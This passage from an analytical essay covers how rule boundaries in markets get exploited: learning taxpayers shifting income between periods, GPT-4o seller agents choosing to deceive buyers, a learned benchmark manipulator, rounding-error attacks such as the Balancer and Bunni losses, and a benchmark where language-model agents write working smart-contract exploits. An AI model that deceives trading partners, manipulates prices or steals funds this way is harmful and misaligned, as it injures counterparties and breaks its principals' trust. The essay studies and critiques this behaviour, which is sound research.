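Even so, about 90 percent of wage earners with dominated incomes, and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed, did not respond to the notch. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to make this mistake. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without obstacles such as inattention and inflexible jobs, the clusters would be ten times larger for wage earners and two to five times larger for the self-employed.

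Kinks have a weaker effect in the United States too. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear clustering at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. Taxpayers also clustered at the income where tax first becomes due, but not at any other kink. In a 1999 version of the paper, Saez found that the clustering where tax begins grew between 1988 and 1994, as people slowly adapted to a tax reform.

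This evidence is more informative about the rules than about the people responding to them. The rule determines where a cluster forms. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), the published version of the Pakistani study, emphasises that a notch can create a large cluster even if people are not very sensitive to tax rates. How many people join the cluster depends on how well they understand the rule and control their income. A bidding program controls its bids exactly, so they may cluster more tightly than people's incomes do. But if the program learns by trial and error, it still has to discover the threshold, and the 5-cent difference at the kink is much easier to miss among random changes in profit than the $10 drop at the notch.

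### Agents that alternated high and low incomes

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train both the taxpayers and the government that taxes them. Four agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade these materials for coins, and build houses from one unit of each material. A house earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the agent's skill. Every action requires labour, and the agents learn to maximise a utility that rises with their accumulated coins and falls with their labour. Without any instruction to specialise, the less skilled agents learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled one mostly built houses.

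Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and contains ten tax periods of 100 steps. The agents can see the tax rates, which apply to seven income brackets. At the end of a period, they pay tax on what they earned in that period, and the government shares the revenue equally among them. The researchers compared four systems:

- no tax at all
- the US federal rates of 2018, which rise with income
- a formula by Saez, which in this economy mostly produced rates that fall with income
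- a learning planner, whose rates rose in some income ranges and fell in others.

Under the last two systems, agents learned to alternate between periods of high and low income, which reduced their total tax. To see why, suppose an agent earns 100 coins over two periods, and the tax rate changes at 50 coins per period.

| Tax rates | Tax on 50, then 50 | Tax on 100, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 50, 10% above | 40 | 25 |
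| 10% up to 50, 40% above | 10 | 25 |
| 25% on everything | 25 | 25 |

When the tax rate falls with income, the high rate applies to the first 50 coins earned in each period. An agent that earns everything in one period instead of two pays the high rate on 50 coins instead of 100. When the rate rises with income, the low rate applies to those first 50 coins, so an agent pays less tax by spreading its income evenly across periods.

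Alternating requires a period boundary as well as a falling rate. If the government added up both periods' income before applying the rates, the order and size of the payments would make no difference. Rising rates reverse the incentive to move income between periods, since an agent with a naturally uneven income can reduce its tax from 25 to 10 by smoothing it out.

In the simulation, alternation is less attractive because the government shares out the revenue. Each of the four agents gets back a quarter of its own tax, so avoiding 15 coins of tax makes an agent only 11.25 coins richer. But an agent's utility depends on the coins it has accumulated, and it has no rent to pay in a bad period, so an uneven income in itself does it almost no harm. The same income would be harder on a person who has to live on it.

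The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* reports no such behaviour under the US federal rates. That supports the explanation based on falling rates, but the federal rates were also fixed, whereas the other two systems could change their rates from one period to the next. Under those two systems, agents might also have saved tax by earning more in periods when rates were low. One could separate the two explanations by running a fixed schedule of falling rates with and without the period boundary.

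Even with the tax avoidance, the planner in the 2020 experiments scored 16 percent higher than the Saez formula on its own objective, which is income equality multiplied by total income.

### Network limits and indispensable generators

Some thresholds come from physical limits. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW) of power, which distant power stations can supply for $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A local power station has the same costs. If the power line into the town can carry 100 MW, the local station has to match the $20 price to sell anything. If the line can carry only 70 MW, the last 30 MW must come from the local station, which can charge any price up to the legal cap. Many electricity markets set a separate price for each location, so the town would then pay the local station's price for all 100 MW.

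*Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025) describes a common measure of this dependence, the Residual Supply Index, which is the supply available without a particular firm divided by the amount the market needs. If the index is below 1, the market can't meet its needs without that firm. When the line's capacity falls from 100 MW to 70 MW, the local station's index falls from 1 to 0.7.

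Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained four generators to bid in a network of seven locations. They tested three levels of demand and three sets of costs, each with and without limits on the power lines. Each generator learned one number, which set how steeply its asking price rose above its cost. That number could take any value in a continuous range, so a price grid can't explain the results.

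Prices were usually only modestly above the competitive level without line limits, but much higher with them. The generators' capacities help explain why. The four generators can produce 157 MW together, and total demand peaks at 96 MW. Without the largest, the other three could still supply 115 MW, which gives an index of about 1.2. No generator is therefore indispensable unless a line limit prevents the others from reaching its customers.

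The researchers then looked for collusion in three of the cases with line limits, chosen because they seemed suspicious and suitable for testing. They made one generator maximise its immediate profit and watched how the others responded. In the two cases with low demand, rivals lowered their bids, which hurt the deviating generator, and later raised them again. Rivals did not respond this way in the third case, which had medium demand. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call the first two cases consistent with collusion and the third "structural market power".

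But even in the first two cases, high bids did not depend on retaliation. When the researchers removed most of the generators' memory and most of the weight they gave to future profits, the retaliation disappeared, but bids did not generally fall. The disappearance is weak evidence of collusion in any case, since retaliation requires memory. The training method may also have made coordination easier than it would be between real competitors, because the networks that evaluated each generator's bids could use information about the whole market.

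These high bids are better described as ordinary market power than as boundary exploits. The local station in the example profits because its customers have no other supplier for the last 30 MW. Its profit doesn't depend on staying close to a threshold. If the line could carry only 60 MW, the station would have 40 MW to sell at a high price. The bids do seem to pass the boundary test, because most of the extra profit disappears without the line limits. But those limits are physical, and deleting one from the market software wouldn't allow a real line to carry more power.

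Agents can still exploit a power line's capacity limit if they can cause the congestion they are paid to relieve. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a local grid whose operator pays aggregators (firms that control batteries) to reduce the load on a line when planned use exceeds its capacity. For example, if a line can carry 10 MW and planned use is 9.5 MW, the operator pays nothing. If an aggregator then plans to charge its batteries at 1 MW, planned use rises to 10.5 MW and the operator has to pay someone to reduce it.

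The aggregators learned charging plans that had this effect. In a market with 24 of them, the share of periods in which the operator bought relief rose from 5.0 to 18.7 percent. When the operator left this charging out of its calculation, its purchases and the aggregators' profits fell sharply. The line's capacity was the same in both cases. The extra profit came from the rule for measuring planned use, so this is a boundary exploit.

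### Bidding up to a cap

Some electricity markets automatically limit the bids of indispensable generators. In New England, such a generator may bid above its reference level, an estimate of a competitive bid, by up to $100 or 300 percent, whichever is less. If it bids above that limit and raises the market price too much, the market operator replaces its bid with the reference level. A generator with a reference level of $40 can therefore bid $140 safely, but a bid of $141 may become a bid of $40. Because of this notch, the best bid is often just below the threshold.

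Fusar Bassini and colleagues tested whether real generators respond to this rule, using bids from 2018 and 2019. They compared firms' bids just above and just below the point at which a firm becomes indispensable. In New England, 26 of the 74 firms they analysed changed their highest bids significantly, with a median reduction of about $4 per MWh. These firms were larger than average. Across the whole market, the average reduction was about $1, which could be due to chance.

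The firms may have responded weakly because the limits were too loose to matter to most of them. In the researchers' simulation of the 2019 market, the rule would not have replaced a bid in any hour. Firms also can't always tell when they are indispensable. Fusar Bassini and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which rational bidders knew when the limit applied and bid right up to it, and experiments in which human participants inflated their own reference levels. A generator's past bids can help determine its reference level, so a patient agent can move the threshold as well as stay below it.

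An agent that never stops exploring should aim below the limit, and the more it explores, the further below it should aim. Suppose the generator with the $140 limit earns its bid minus a cost of $40, and any higher bid is always reduced to $40. If it explores by adding a random amount between −$5 and $5 to its intended bid, aiming for $140 takes it over the limit half the time and earns about $49 on average. Aiming for $135 never takes it over the limit and earns $95 on average.

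Agents have reason to price at a cap only if they could otherwise charge more. In *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020), large or colluding generators learned to raise prices in a simulated market without a cap. With a cap, the average accepted price did not simply rise to the cap. Competition can keep prices below it.

Agents can also cluster at a limit because they haven't found anything better. The aggregators that Pan and colleagues trained kept their prices close to the minimum the market allowed. In two versions of this market, a single aggregator could have earned more by charging over three times the minimum. But a slightly higher price reduced its profit, because the operator bought from cheaper rivals instead. Learning algorithms that improve their prices in small steps are unlikely to get past this drop in profit, so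 the aggregators stayed near the minimum.

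## Batches, deadlines and measurement windows

Some rules depend on when traders act rather than on their prices or incomes. An order trades in the current batch if it arrives just before the batch closes, but waits for the next one if it arrives a millisecond later. A seller's reputation stops mattering after the seller's last sale. A trade affects a benchmark price only if it happens during the benchmark's measurement window.

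### Why trade in batches

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive, so the fastest trader wins every race. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share for $10 when news raises its value to $11. The market maker tries to cancel the offer before other firms can buy at the old price, which traders call sniping. If the market maker and nine equally fast firms react, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Otherwise the market maker loses a dollar, which it has to recover by charging ordinary customers more. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) uses an example like this to explain why the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015.

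In a frequent batch auction, the exchange clears orders together at short intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second. If the market maker is as fast as the snipers, its cancellation arrives in the same batch as their orders, and the exchange removes the old offer before anyone can buy at that price. Firms then gain much less from being a microsecond faster.

Mavroudis (2019), in *Libra*, calculates how much a batch helps a slower trader. Two traders react to the same news, but one trader's order arrives later by a time d. If the news is equally likely to come at any point in a batch of length L, both orders land in the same batch with probability (L − d)/L. Assuming that each trader then wins half the time, the slower trader's chance of winning is

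½ × (L − d)/L

or zero if d is longer than the batch.

| Batch length | Slower by 1 millisecond | Slower by 100 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No batches | 0% | 0% |
| 2 milliseconds | 25% | 0% |
| 3 milliseconds | 33% | 0% |
| 10 milliseconds | 45% | 0% |
| 100 milliseconds | 49.5% | 0% |
| 1 second | 49.95% | 45% |

Traders whose computers are far from the exchange typically have a delay of 100 milliseconds. Very short batches therefore even out small differences in delay between professional firms but don't help traders who are further away.

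### The race at the cut-off

Speed still decides the outcome when a cut-off falls between the two orders, which happens in a share d/L of races, where d is the slower trader's delay and L is the batch length. With a delay of one millisecond, that is half of all races for two-millisecond batches and one in a thousand for one-second batches.

The end of a batch is the best time to submit an order, because a trader who waits can use all the news that has arrived since the batch opened. Mavroudis warns that traders may "bang the close" by submitting orders at the last moment. They may also ask for more than they want, in case the exchange has to ration what is available.

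The faster trader's advantage moves with the cut-off, but it isn't a boundary exploit, because shorter batches make it larger. Halving the batch length doubles the number of cut-offs and so doubles the share of races that speed decides. With no cut-offs at all, the faster trader wins every race. Making price steps smaller, by contrast, usually reduces the profit from exploiting them.

A cut-off can also lead to low bids. Schlegel (2023), in *Transaction Ordering Auctions*, studies two bidders on a blockchain who each want their transaction to go first, for example to profit from a price gap between two exchanges. Each bidder's value for going first, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other bidder doesn't know it. The higher bid in a batch goes first and its owner pays that bid. Suppose a bidder knows that its own order will make the cut-off and that its rival's will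 do so with probability T. Its equilibrium bid is

b = v² / (2 × [v + (1 − T)/T])

The table shows the bid of someone with a value of 0.8, and the expected profit averaged over all values.

| Chance that the rival makes the cut-off | Bid | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Each bidder is only responding to the good chance that its rival will be late, but an auctioneer who saw bids fall from 0.40 to 0.03 might suspect collusion.

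The pattern changes if a bidder is as unsure about its own order as about its rival's. Bids are then lowest when an order is equally likely to land in this batch or the next. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.35 when each order has a 90 percent chance of making the cut-off, 0.25 at 50 percent, and 0.35 at 10 percent. The bid rises again at 10 percent because both orders will probably be late, so the bidders expect to compete in the next batch.

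Schlegel also lets the bidders pay for faster connections before the auction, and concludes that they spend so much on speed that their expected profit is zero. This seems too strong. The proof applies a formula for the bidders' delays to delays longer than any bidder would choose, where the formula gives probabilities above 1. In one of Schlegel's examples, a connection costs 0.01 divided by its delay in batch lengths. Correcting the error gives each bidder a profit of about 0.085, roughly half of what it would earn if both orders always arrived in time at no cost. Speed helps only with opportunities that appear near the cut-off, so bidders have no reason to spend their profits from earlier opportunities on it.

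These are equilibrium calculations without learning agents. A Q-learning bidder could discover the low late bids only if its Q-table distinguished opportunities that appear early in a batch from those that appear late.

### Simulated markets with different clearing intervals

Researchers have simulated batch markets with many traders, mostly using empirical game-theoretic analysis. They write a short list of trading strategies, simulate the market with many different mixes of them, and record what each strategy earns. They then look for a Nash equilibrium among the listed strategies. The traders in the four simulation studies below get their strategies from this kind of analysis rather than learning by trial and error, so they can't discover ways to exploit the cut-off that aren't on the researchers' list.

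In a chapter of *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Brinkman (2018) used the method to compare clearing intervals. The chapter has the same title as a 2017 paper by Brinkman and Michael Wellman. In the simulations, traders arrive at random times to buy or sell an asset whose value changes while their orders wait. The table shows the share of possible gains from trade they achieved in the longer simulations.

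| Traders | Risk of trading on outdated information | Continuous trading | Best clearing interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Low | 83% | 92% |
| 58 | Low | 83% | 93% |
| 238 | Low | 84% | 95% |
| 58 | High | 72% | 72% |
| 238 | High | 66% | 67% |

Batches helped in the low-risk markets because the exchange could choose the best matches from a larger pool of orders. If the interval between batches was too long, traders had too few chances to trade and the gains fell sharply. Batches offered almost no improvement where the asset's value was harder to predict.

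In some simulations, traders could choose strategies of demanding less profit from a trade as the end of the batch approached. A trader who arrives late has fresher information and so can accept a smaller profit. At least one such strategy appeared in 82 percent of the equilibria, so taking account of the timing benefited individual traders, but it hardly changed how well the market worked. The traders couldn't choose when to arrive, so the simulations didn't test whether they would compete to arrive just before the cut-off.

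In *Strategic Market Choice*, Wah, Hurd and Wellman let 21 fast and 21 slow traders choose between a continuous market and a batch market. Slow traders often moved to the batch market to avoid fast traders, who followed them. In each equilibrium the researchers found, all traders chose the same market. In one setting, slow traders gained a total of 5,251 when everyone chose the continuous market, and 6,202 or 6,532 when everyone chose the batch market. However, fast traders in this model differ from slow ones only in arriving twice as often. The researchers note that the model has no strategic timing, which rules out late sniping by assumption.

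A market can also clear when a certain condition is met instead of at fixed times. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2021), in *Call Markets with Adaptive Clearing Intervals*, found that random intervals performed about as well as fixed ones of the same average length. They also tested a sudden rush in which buy orders outnumbered sell orders 100 to 1. The price changed by 32 percent with fixed intervals, but by only 21 percent when the market cleared as soon as the imbalance became extreme. This rule creates a new threshold, so a trader who could submit enough orders on one side could decide when the market clears. The strategies available to traders in the study didn't include this.

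### What batches cost

Batches also make traders wait. Aldridge (2026), in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, ranks batch auctions below both ordinary exchanges and dark pools, which are private trading venues that hide waiting orders. The ranking holds when traders arrive at a moderate rate and private information is limited. A trader waits half the length of a batch on average, and might then not trade if too many others want the same side. Halving the batch length would halve this wait but also double the share of races that speed decides.

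Customers may also pay more in a batch auction if some of them have private information. In an example from Eibelshäuser and Smetak, a seller has two shares, and one or two buy orders will arrive with equal probability. Because buyers may have private information, each share is worth $1 if one order arrives and $2 if two do. Every buyer pays the highest asking price that the exchange accepts.

If the seller asks $1 for the first share and $2 for the second, it breaks even whether one or two orders arrive. If it asks $1.50 for the first, it gains 50 cents when one order arrives and still breaks even when two do. A rival that undercuts it by offering a share for $1.40 loses money on average. The rival gains 40 cents if one order arrives, but if two arrive, the clearing price is $1.50 and it loses 50 cents by selling a share worth $2. The higher price therefore survives without collusion or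 any threat of retaliation.

Real markets provide some evidence in favour of batches. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite a study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. The study found that the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower under batch auctions, although trading volume was lower.

Learning agents could change the comparison. A batch auction makes everyone's orders take effect together, and simultaneous repricing kept prices high among the memoryless sellers studied by Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos. Those sellers set their own prices, whereas a batch auction gives all trades the same price, so the result may not carry over. An experiment with learning market makers in both kinds of market would help settle this.

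### Fake orders in a batch market

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets* (Liu, Polukarov and colleagues, 2022) adds a spoofer to a continuous market and to a batch market. The spoofer follows a fixed script, posting 200 fake buy orders just below the highest price any buyer is offering and replacing them whenever that price changes. The aim is to sell later at a higher price. Some of the other traders use recent orders to estimate which prices are likely to be accepted, so fake orders can mislead them. These traders use a fixed formula and don't learn which strategies are profitable.

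In one version with 200 traders, the spoofer gained 6,664 in the continuous market but lost 20,796 in the batch market. About three of its fake orders traded in the continuous market and about 1,457 in the batch market. It could cancel its orders as soon as prices moved in the continuous market, but in the batch market it saw no new prices until the market cleared, and by then its fake orders might have traded. Spoofers that reacted slowly also lost money in the continuous market, which supports this explanation.

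The failed spoofing still reduced the market's efficiency from 77 to 60 percent, although the other traders gained at the spoofer's expense. When the researchers let every trader spoof, traders chose to do so 18 to 29 percent of the time in the continuous market and never in the batch market.

A learning spoofer wouldn't keep following a script that loses so much money. It could cancel its orders just before each batch clears, but then nobody would see them, because the market publishes new prices only after clearing. To mislead anyone, it has to leave its orders in place while the market clears and risk buying. It could reduce that risk by posting fewer orders or bidding less. The batch rule probably makes spoofing harder, but the size of the loss in this experiment is weak evidence of what a learning agent would do, because it results largely from the script.

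### Last rounds and first rounds

A seller that plans to stay in a market has a reason to protect its reputation, but loses that reason at its last sale. Human sellers respond to this change in incentive. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite a study in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44 percent before the sellers left the site.

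Lei and colleagues tested whether language models do the same by simulating an online shop with ten sellers and ten buyers, all based on GPT-4o. They ran each market five times, for ten rounds each time. Prices were fixed, but sellers chose what to make and how to advertise it.

| What the seller makes | What it advertises | Cost | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $8 | $4 |
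| Low quality | Low quality | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $2 | $8 | $6 |

Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could then leave a good or bad rating, which became public after a delay.

The researchers also questioned the sellers in every round, without storing the questions or answers in the sellers' memory. One question asked sellers to imagine that this was the final round, after which their reputations would be deleted, and to choose between selling low quality to maximise profit and remaining honest. All the sellers chose low quality. Another question asked how they would approach the start of the market, when buyers can't see a seller's history. In 43 percent of answers, sellers chose to exploit the buyers' ignorance rather than build a good reputation.

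Lei and colleagues conclude that every seller plans to defect at the end. But the question includes the deadline, a suggestion to exploit it and a statement that doing so is profitable, and the sellers' instructions made total profit their only goal. The answers show that GPT-4o recognises a last-round incentive when someone points it out, but they are weaker evidence that it would look for one.

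The sellers' behaviour didn't match their answers. Together, they had enough money to make 90 low-quality products per round. They made about 48 in the first round but only 10 to 13 in each later round, including the last, so they didn't all switch to low quality at the end. Over all ten rounds, about 46 of 357 sales were counterfeits, meaning low-quality products advertised as high-quality. Sellers made roughly 150 low-quality products, so they advertised most of them honestly. They may therefore have made so many in the first round more because they were trying things out than because they planned to cheat buyers early.

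The sellers' written reasoning shows some signs of a deadline effect. When they explained decisions to sell counterfeits, themes of deception became much more common in rounds eight to ten.

Buyers in this market had enough money to buy everything on offer, so bad ratings never lost a seller a sale, and cheating was no more profitable in the last round than in any other. A seller who spent its whole budget on counterfeits would have earned $54 per round, compared with $16 for honest high-quality goods. A Q-learning seller would probably have learned to cheat all the time. The GPT-4o sellers cheated much less, perhaps because their instructions said that a good rating might attract buyers. If they believed this, it makes sense that they would cheat more in a hypothetical round after which ratings no longer exist.

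A better test would give buyers less money, so that ratings affect sales. The researchers could then tell some sellers that the market ends after round 10 and others that it ends after round 20. If only the first group cheated more in round 10, the deadline would be the cause.

### Prices measured in a window

Many financial contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published price based on trades in another market. Zhang (2019) notes that the contracts tied to a benchmark are often much larger than the trades that determine it. A trader with a large contract can therefore profit by making a small, unprofitable trade that moves the benchmark.

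Suppose a share is worth $100, and each share someone buys raises the price by one cent until the price resets to $100 at the end of the minute. A trader has a contract that pays the benchmark price, which is the last price before the reset, on 1,000 shares. If the trader buys 100 shares, the price rises to $101. The trader pays about $50 more than the shares are worth but gains $1,000 on the contract. Without the contract, the purchase would lose about $50.

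Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market with a manipulator of this kind. The manipulator followed a simple fixed type of strategy in one version and learned its strategy through deep reinforcement learning in another. The other traders didn't learn. As in the example, the manipulator earned less from trading but more than made up for it through the benchmark. The traders' combined gains rose, but only because they included the manipulator's benchmark profit. Anyone holding the opposite side of the contract would lose.

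Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, had already found the same pattern in a market where no trader learned. This suggests that the incentive comes from the contract rather than from learning. The version with a learning agent shows that an agent can find a profitable manipulation from its rewards. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary trading agent would do so, because the researchers set out to create a manipulator. But any agent whose rewards depend on a contract tied to a benchmark has the same incentive.

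A longer window makes manipulation less profitable. In the example, the trader can make at most $5,000 with a one-minute window, by buying 1,000 shares. If the benchmark is instead the average of the prices at the end of ten successive minutes, moving it by a dollar requires buying 100 shares in each minute, and the trader's maximum profit falls by 90 percent, to $500.

### Australia's half-hour average

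Australia's solution for electricity was to shorten the window. The market covering the country's eastern and southern states sets a new price every five minutes, but until October 2021 it paid generators the average of the six prices in each half-hour. It now pays them the price for each five-minute interval.

Suppose the price is $60 per megawatt-hour in five of the intervals and $12,000 in the other, for an average of $2,050. The table shows what a generator with a constant output of 100 megawatts earns, depending on when it runs.

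| When the generator runs | Paid the half-hour average | Paid each five-minute price |
|---|---|---|
| All six intervals | $102,500 | $102,500 |
| Only during the price spike | $17,083 | $100,000 |
| Only in the other five intervals | $85,417 | $2,500 |

Under the old rule, a generator could earn $85,417 without producing any electricity when it was most needed. If the price spiked in the first interval, generators had a reason to rush to produce afterwards, even if they had to offer negative prices to be chosen. The average would still have been about $1,167 if the price had dropped to the market's minimum of −$1,000 in all five remaining intervals. A generator that had already run for 25 minutes could withdraw its power in the last interval, help cause a spike, and collect a higher price for electricity it had already supplied. A bidding agent that tracked the time and the prices so far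 could have learned either strategy from its payments, much as the simulated taxpayers in *The AI Economist* learned to move income between tax periods.

These were boundary exploits, because the extra profit disappears when each unit of electricity earns the price of its own interval. The change doesn't remove ordinary market power, though. A company with several power stations can still withdraw one to raise the price the others receive.

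Shortening the window helped in this case because the average gave generators the same price for electricity produced at times when its value was very different. A benchmark contract doesn't have this problem, since it pays on a fixed quantity no matter when anyone trades, so a shorter window would only make it cheaper for traders to move the price.

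## Rounding errors that can be repeated

Rounding usually changes a payment by less than the smallest coin, which is too little to matter. A trader can profit from the error when it is in their favour, they can repeat it, and each repetition gains more than it costs.

### How fractions of a cent add up

A shop sells units for 0.9 cents each and rounds each bill down to a whole cent. A buyer who orders 1,000 units together pays $9.00, but one who places 1,000 separate orders for one unit pays nothing, because each 0.9-cent bill is rounded down to zero.

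Suppose the shop adds a fee of one cent per order. The buyer now pays a cent for each 0.9-cent unit and loses money. The fee works for orders of any size, since rounding down to whole cents never gives away a full cent. But the profit returns if buyers can combine their orders in a batch and pay one fee for all of them, while the shop still rounds each order separately. (This kind of batch holds one trader's orders, whereas a batch auction pools the orders of many.)

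| How the buyer gets 1,000 units | Charge for units | Fees | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, no fee | $9.00 | $0 | $0 |
| 1,000 orders, no fee | $0 | $0 | $9.00 |
| 1,000 orders, one fee each | $0 | $10.00 | −$1.00 |
| 1,000 orders in a batch, one fee in total | $0 | $0.01 | $8.99 |
| The same batch, but the shop rounds only the total | $9.00 | $0.01 | −$0.01 |

In general, a batch that repeats a rounding error n times earns

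profit = n × (g − c) − F

where g is the gain from each error, c is the cost of adding one more order to the batch, and F is the fee for the whole batch. In the example, g is 0.9 cents, c is zero and F is one cent, so a batch of two orders already makes a profit. If each order also cost half a cent to process, the buyer would need at least three, and 1,000 would earn $3.99. If processing cost 0.9 cents or more, no batch would pay.

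Rounding up would remove the profit, because an order for one unit would then cost a full cent. Rounding to the nearest cent would also remove the profit on one-unit orders, but an order for six units would cost 5 cents instead of 5.4, and the buyer could repeat that order.

A Q-learning agent could find the batch only if its list of actions included batches, but a language-model agent that writes its own trading programs could come up with one itself.

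### The Balancer loss

On 3 November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer and several copies of it. Balancer lets users trade cryptocurrencies against shared pools through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold assets and carry out trades automatically. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) gave an early estimate of $128 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the loss at over $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

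Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) explain the attack for OpenZeppelin, a security firm that had audited earlier versions of the code. Before calculating a swap, Balancer converted token amounts to a common scale and always rounded the result down, whether the trader was paying or receiving that token. In some swaps, this understated what the trader owed.

The rounding error was negligible at normal balances, so the attackers first reduced the pools' balances to tiny amounts, which made the error a noticeable part of each trade. When an amount is only ten units, rounding away most of a unit removes more than 5% of it.

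Balancer also let traders combine many swaps in one transaction and settle only the net result at the end. Gizmodo explains that this feature is meant to save users gas, the fee for each blockchain transaction. The attackers used it like the shop's one-cent batch, repeating the rounding error until they had drained most of the money in the pools.

Balancer's developers knew about the one-way rounding. They wrote in a code comment that a swap should normally round the incoming token's balance up and the outgoing token's balance down, but that they expected the effect of doing otherwise "to be minimal". An earlier version of the comment added that there would be no error unless someone changed how a pool scaled its amounts, which new types of pool did in 2021.

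Trail of Bits reported the same weakness in another type of Balancer pool in October 2021, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. The auditors couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the rounding there, so they rated the finding "undetermined severity". In 2022, they reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but the shared arithmetic code was outside the scope of that review.

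Nobody has established that AI was involved in the attack. Halborn, another security firm, notes that the attackers' program contained leftover debugging lines, which language models often include and programmers usually remove to save on gas fees. Gizmodo reports that Chris Krebs, a former head of US cybersecurity, saw the program's sophistication as a possible sign of AI. Both clues are weak, and they are nearly opposites, since the first suggests carelessness and the second skill. Even if a language model wrote the program, a person could have found the flaw.

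### Why rounding in the market's favour is not enough

The standard defence is to round every result in favour of the protocol (the market's own pool of money) rather than the trader. Trail of Bits now considers this rule insufficient because it misses problems that arise over several operations.

The same rounding error can help a market in one trade and hurt it in another. Suppose a shop sets its price by dividing its cash by its stock of tokens. With $109 and 10.9 tokens, the price should be $10. If the shop rounds its stock down to 10 tokens, the price becomes $10.90. That favours the shop when it sells a token but costs it 90 cents when it buys one. The error can be much larger when the stock is small. With $19 and 1.9 tokens, the same rounding raises the price from $10 to $19.

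The shop can fix this by rounding its stock down when it sells and up when it buys, which Balancer's developers described as normal practice. But a rounding direction that is safe in each step can still fail over a sequence of steps. Bunni, another cryptocurrency exchange, lost $8.4 million this way in September 2025. BlockSec explains that during withdrawals, Bunni's code rounded in a direction that made the pool appear to hold less available money than it did. Many small withdrawals made this seemingly cautious figure badly wrong, and the attacker then traded at the distorted price.

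In its report, quoted in The Block's *Bunni cites smart contract rounding error for $8.4 million flash loan exploit*, Bunni concluded that all the rounding directions were "safe in isolation". Bunni reversed one of them, which stopped this attack, but said it was unclear whether the change would make new attacks possible.

Attackers can also raise the value of the unit that the code rounds to. Many lending markets give depositors shares, which they later exchange for their money. If a share is worth one cent, rounding to whole shares causes an error of less than a cent. If an attacker can make each share worth $1,000, the error can be hundreds of dollars, and a single trade may earn many times its fee. OtterSec's *Rounding bugs* explains that this lets such attacks work even with low-value tokens and on blockchains where transactions are expensive.

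Repeating a rounding error is easiest in an almost empty market. Gingu and Xie, writing for OpenZeppelin, describe several attacks that inflated an accounting figure in an empty market. Two of the attacks did not involve rounding in the wrong direction. *SoK* (2025), a review of large losses from smart contracts, lists rounding errors as a cause of losses at three lending markets: $20 million at Sonne Finance, $9.6 million at zkLend and $7.4 million at Hundred Finance. According to Trail of Bits, the flaw that caused Sonne's loss in 2024 was the same one that had caused Hundred Finance's in 2023. An attacker can therefore repeat a rounding error across markets that share code, as well as within one market.

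*A Systematization of Knowledge on DeFi Vaults* (2026) recommends more precise arithmetic, consistent rounding rules, and an offset that acts like extra shares when few real ones exist. The offset prevents a single share from becoming very valuable. More precision makes each error smaller, but as in the token shop, this stops an attacker only if repetition costs something. Once the gain from each error, g, is less than the cost of each repetition, c, the attacker can't profit by repeating it more times.

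Trail of Bits recommends writing down which way every operation must round and why, then testing long sequences of operations before launch.

### What agents can exploit in simulation

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench, a test of whether language-model agents can steal from smart contracts. It uses 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets a contract's source code, a simulated copy of the blockchain from before the attack, and an hour to write a program that makes money. Each model had up to eight attempts per contract.

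Ten models together produced working exploits for 207 contracts. Some of these attacks may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also tested models on contracts that attackers exploited after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced exploits for 19 of those contracts, worth up to $4.6 million.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results for 12 newer cases. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

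| Contracts | Models | Exploited | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 405 | Ten models together | 207 | $550.1 million |
| 34 exploited after the training data ended | Three models together | 19 | $4.6 million |
| 12 newer cases | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | $35 million |

Two contracts account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million total. Dollar totals also depend on how thoroughly an agent exploits a flaw. In one case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same flaw by attacking every affected pool it could find.

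The totals measure revenue rather than profit. Agents started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, so they didn't need to borrow, and they had no competitors. In *Sunk Slippage Is Not a General Cost*, Kou and Shen (2026) examined 901 reproduced exploits and concluded that gas, loan fees and competition are the main costs of most real attacks.

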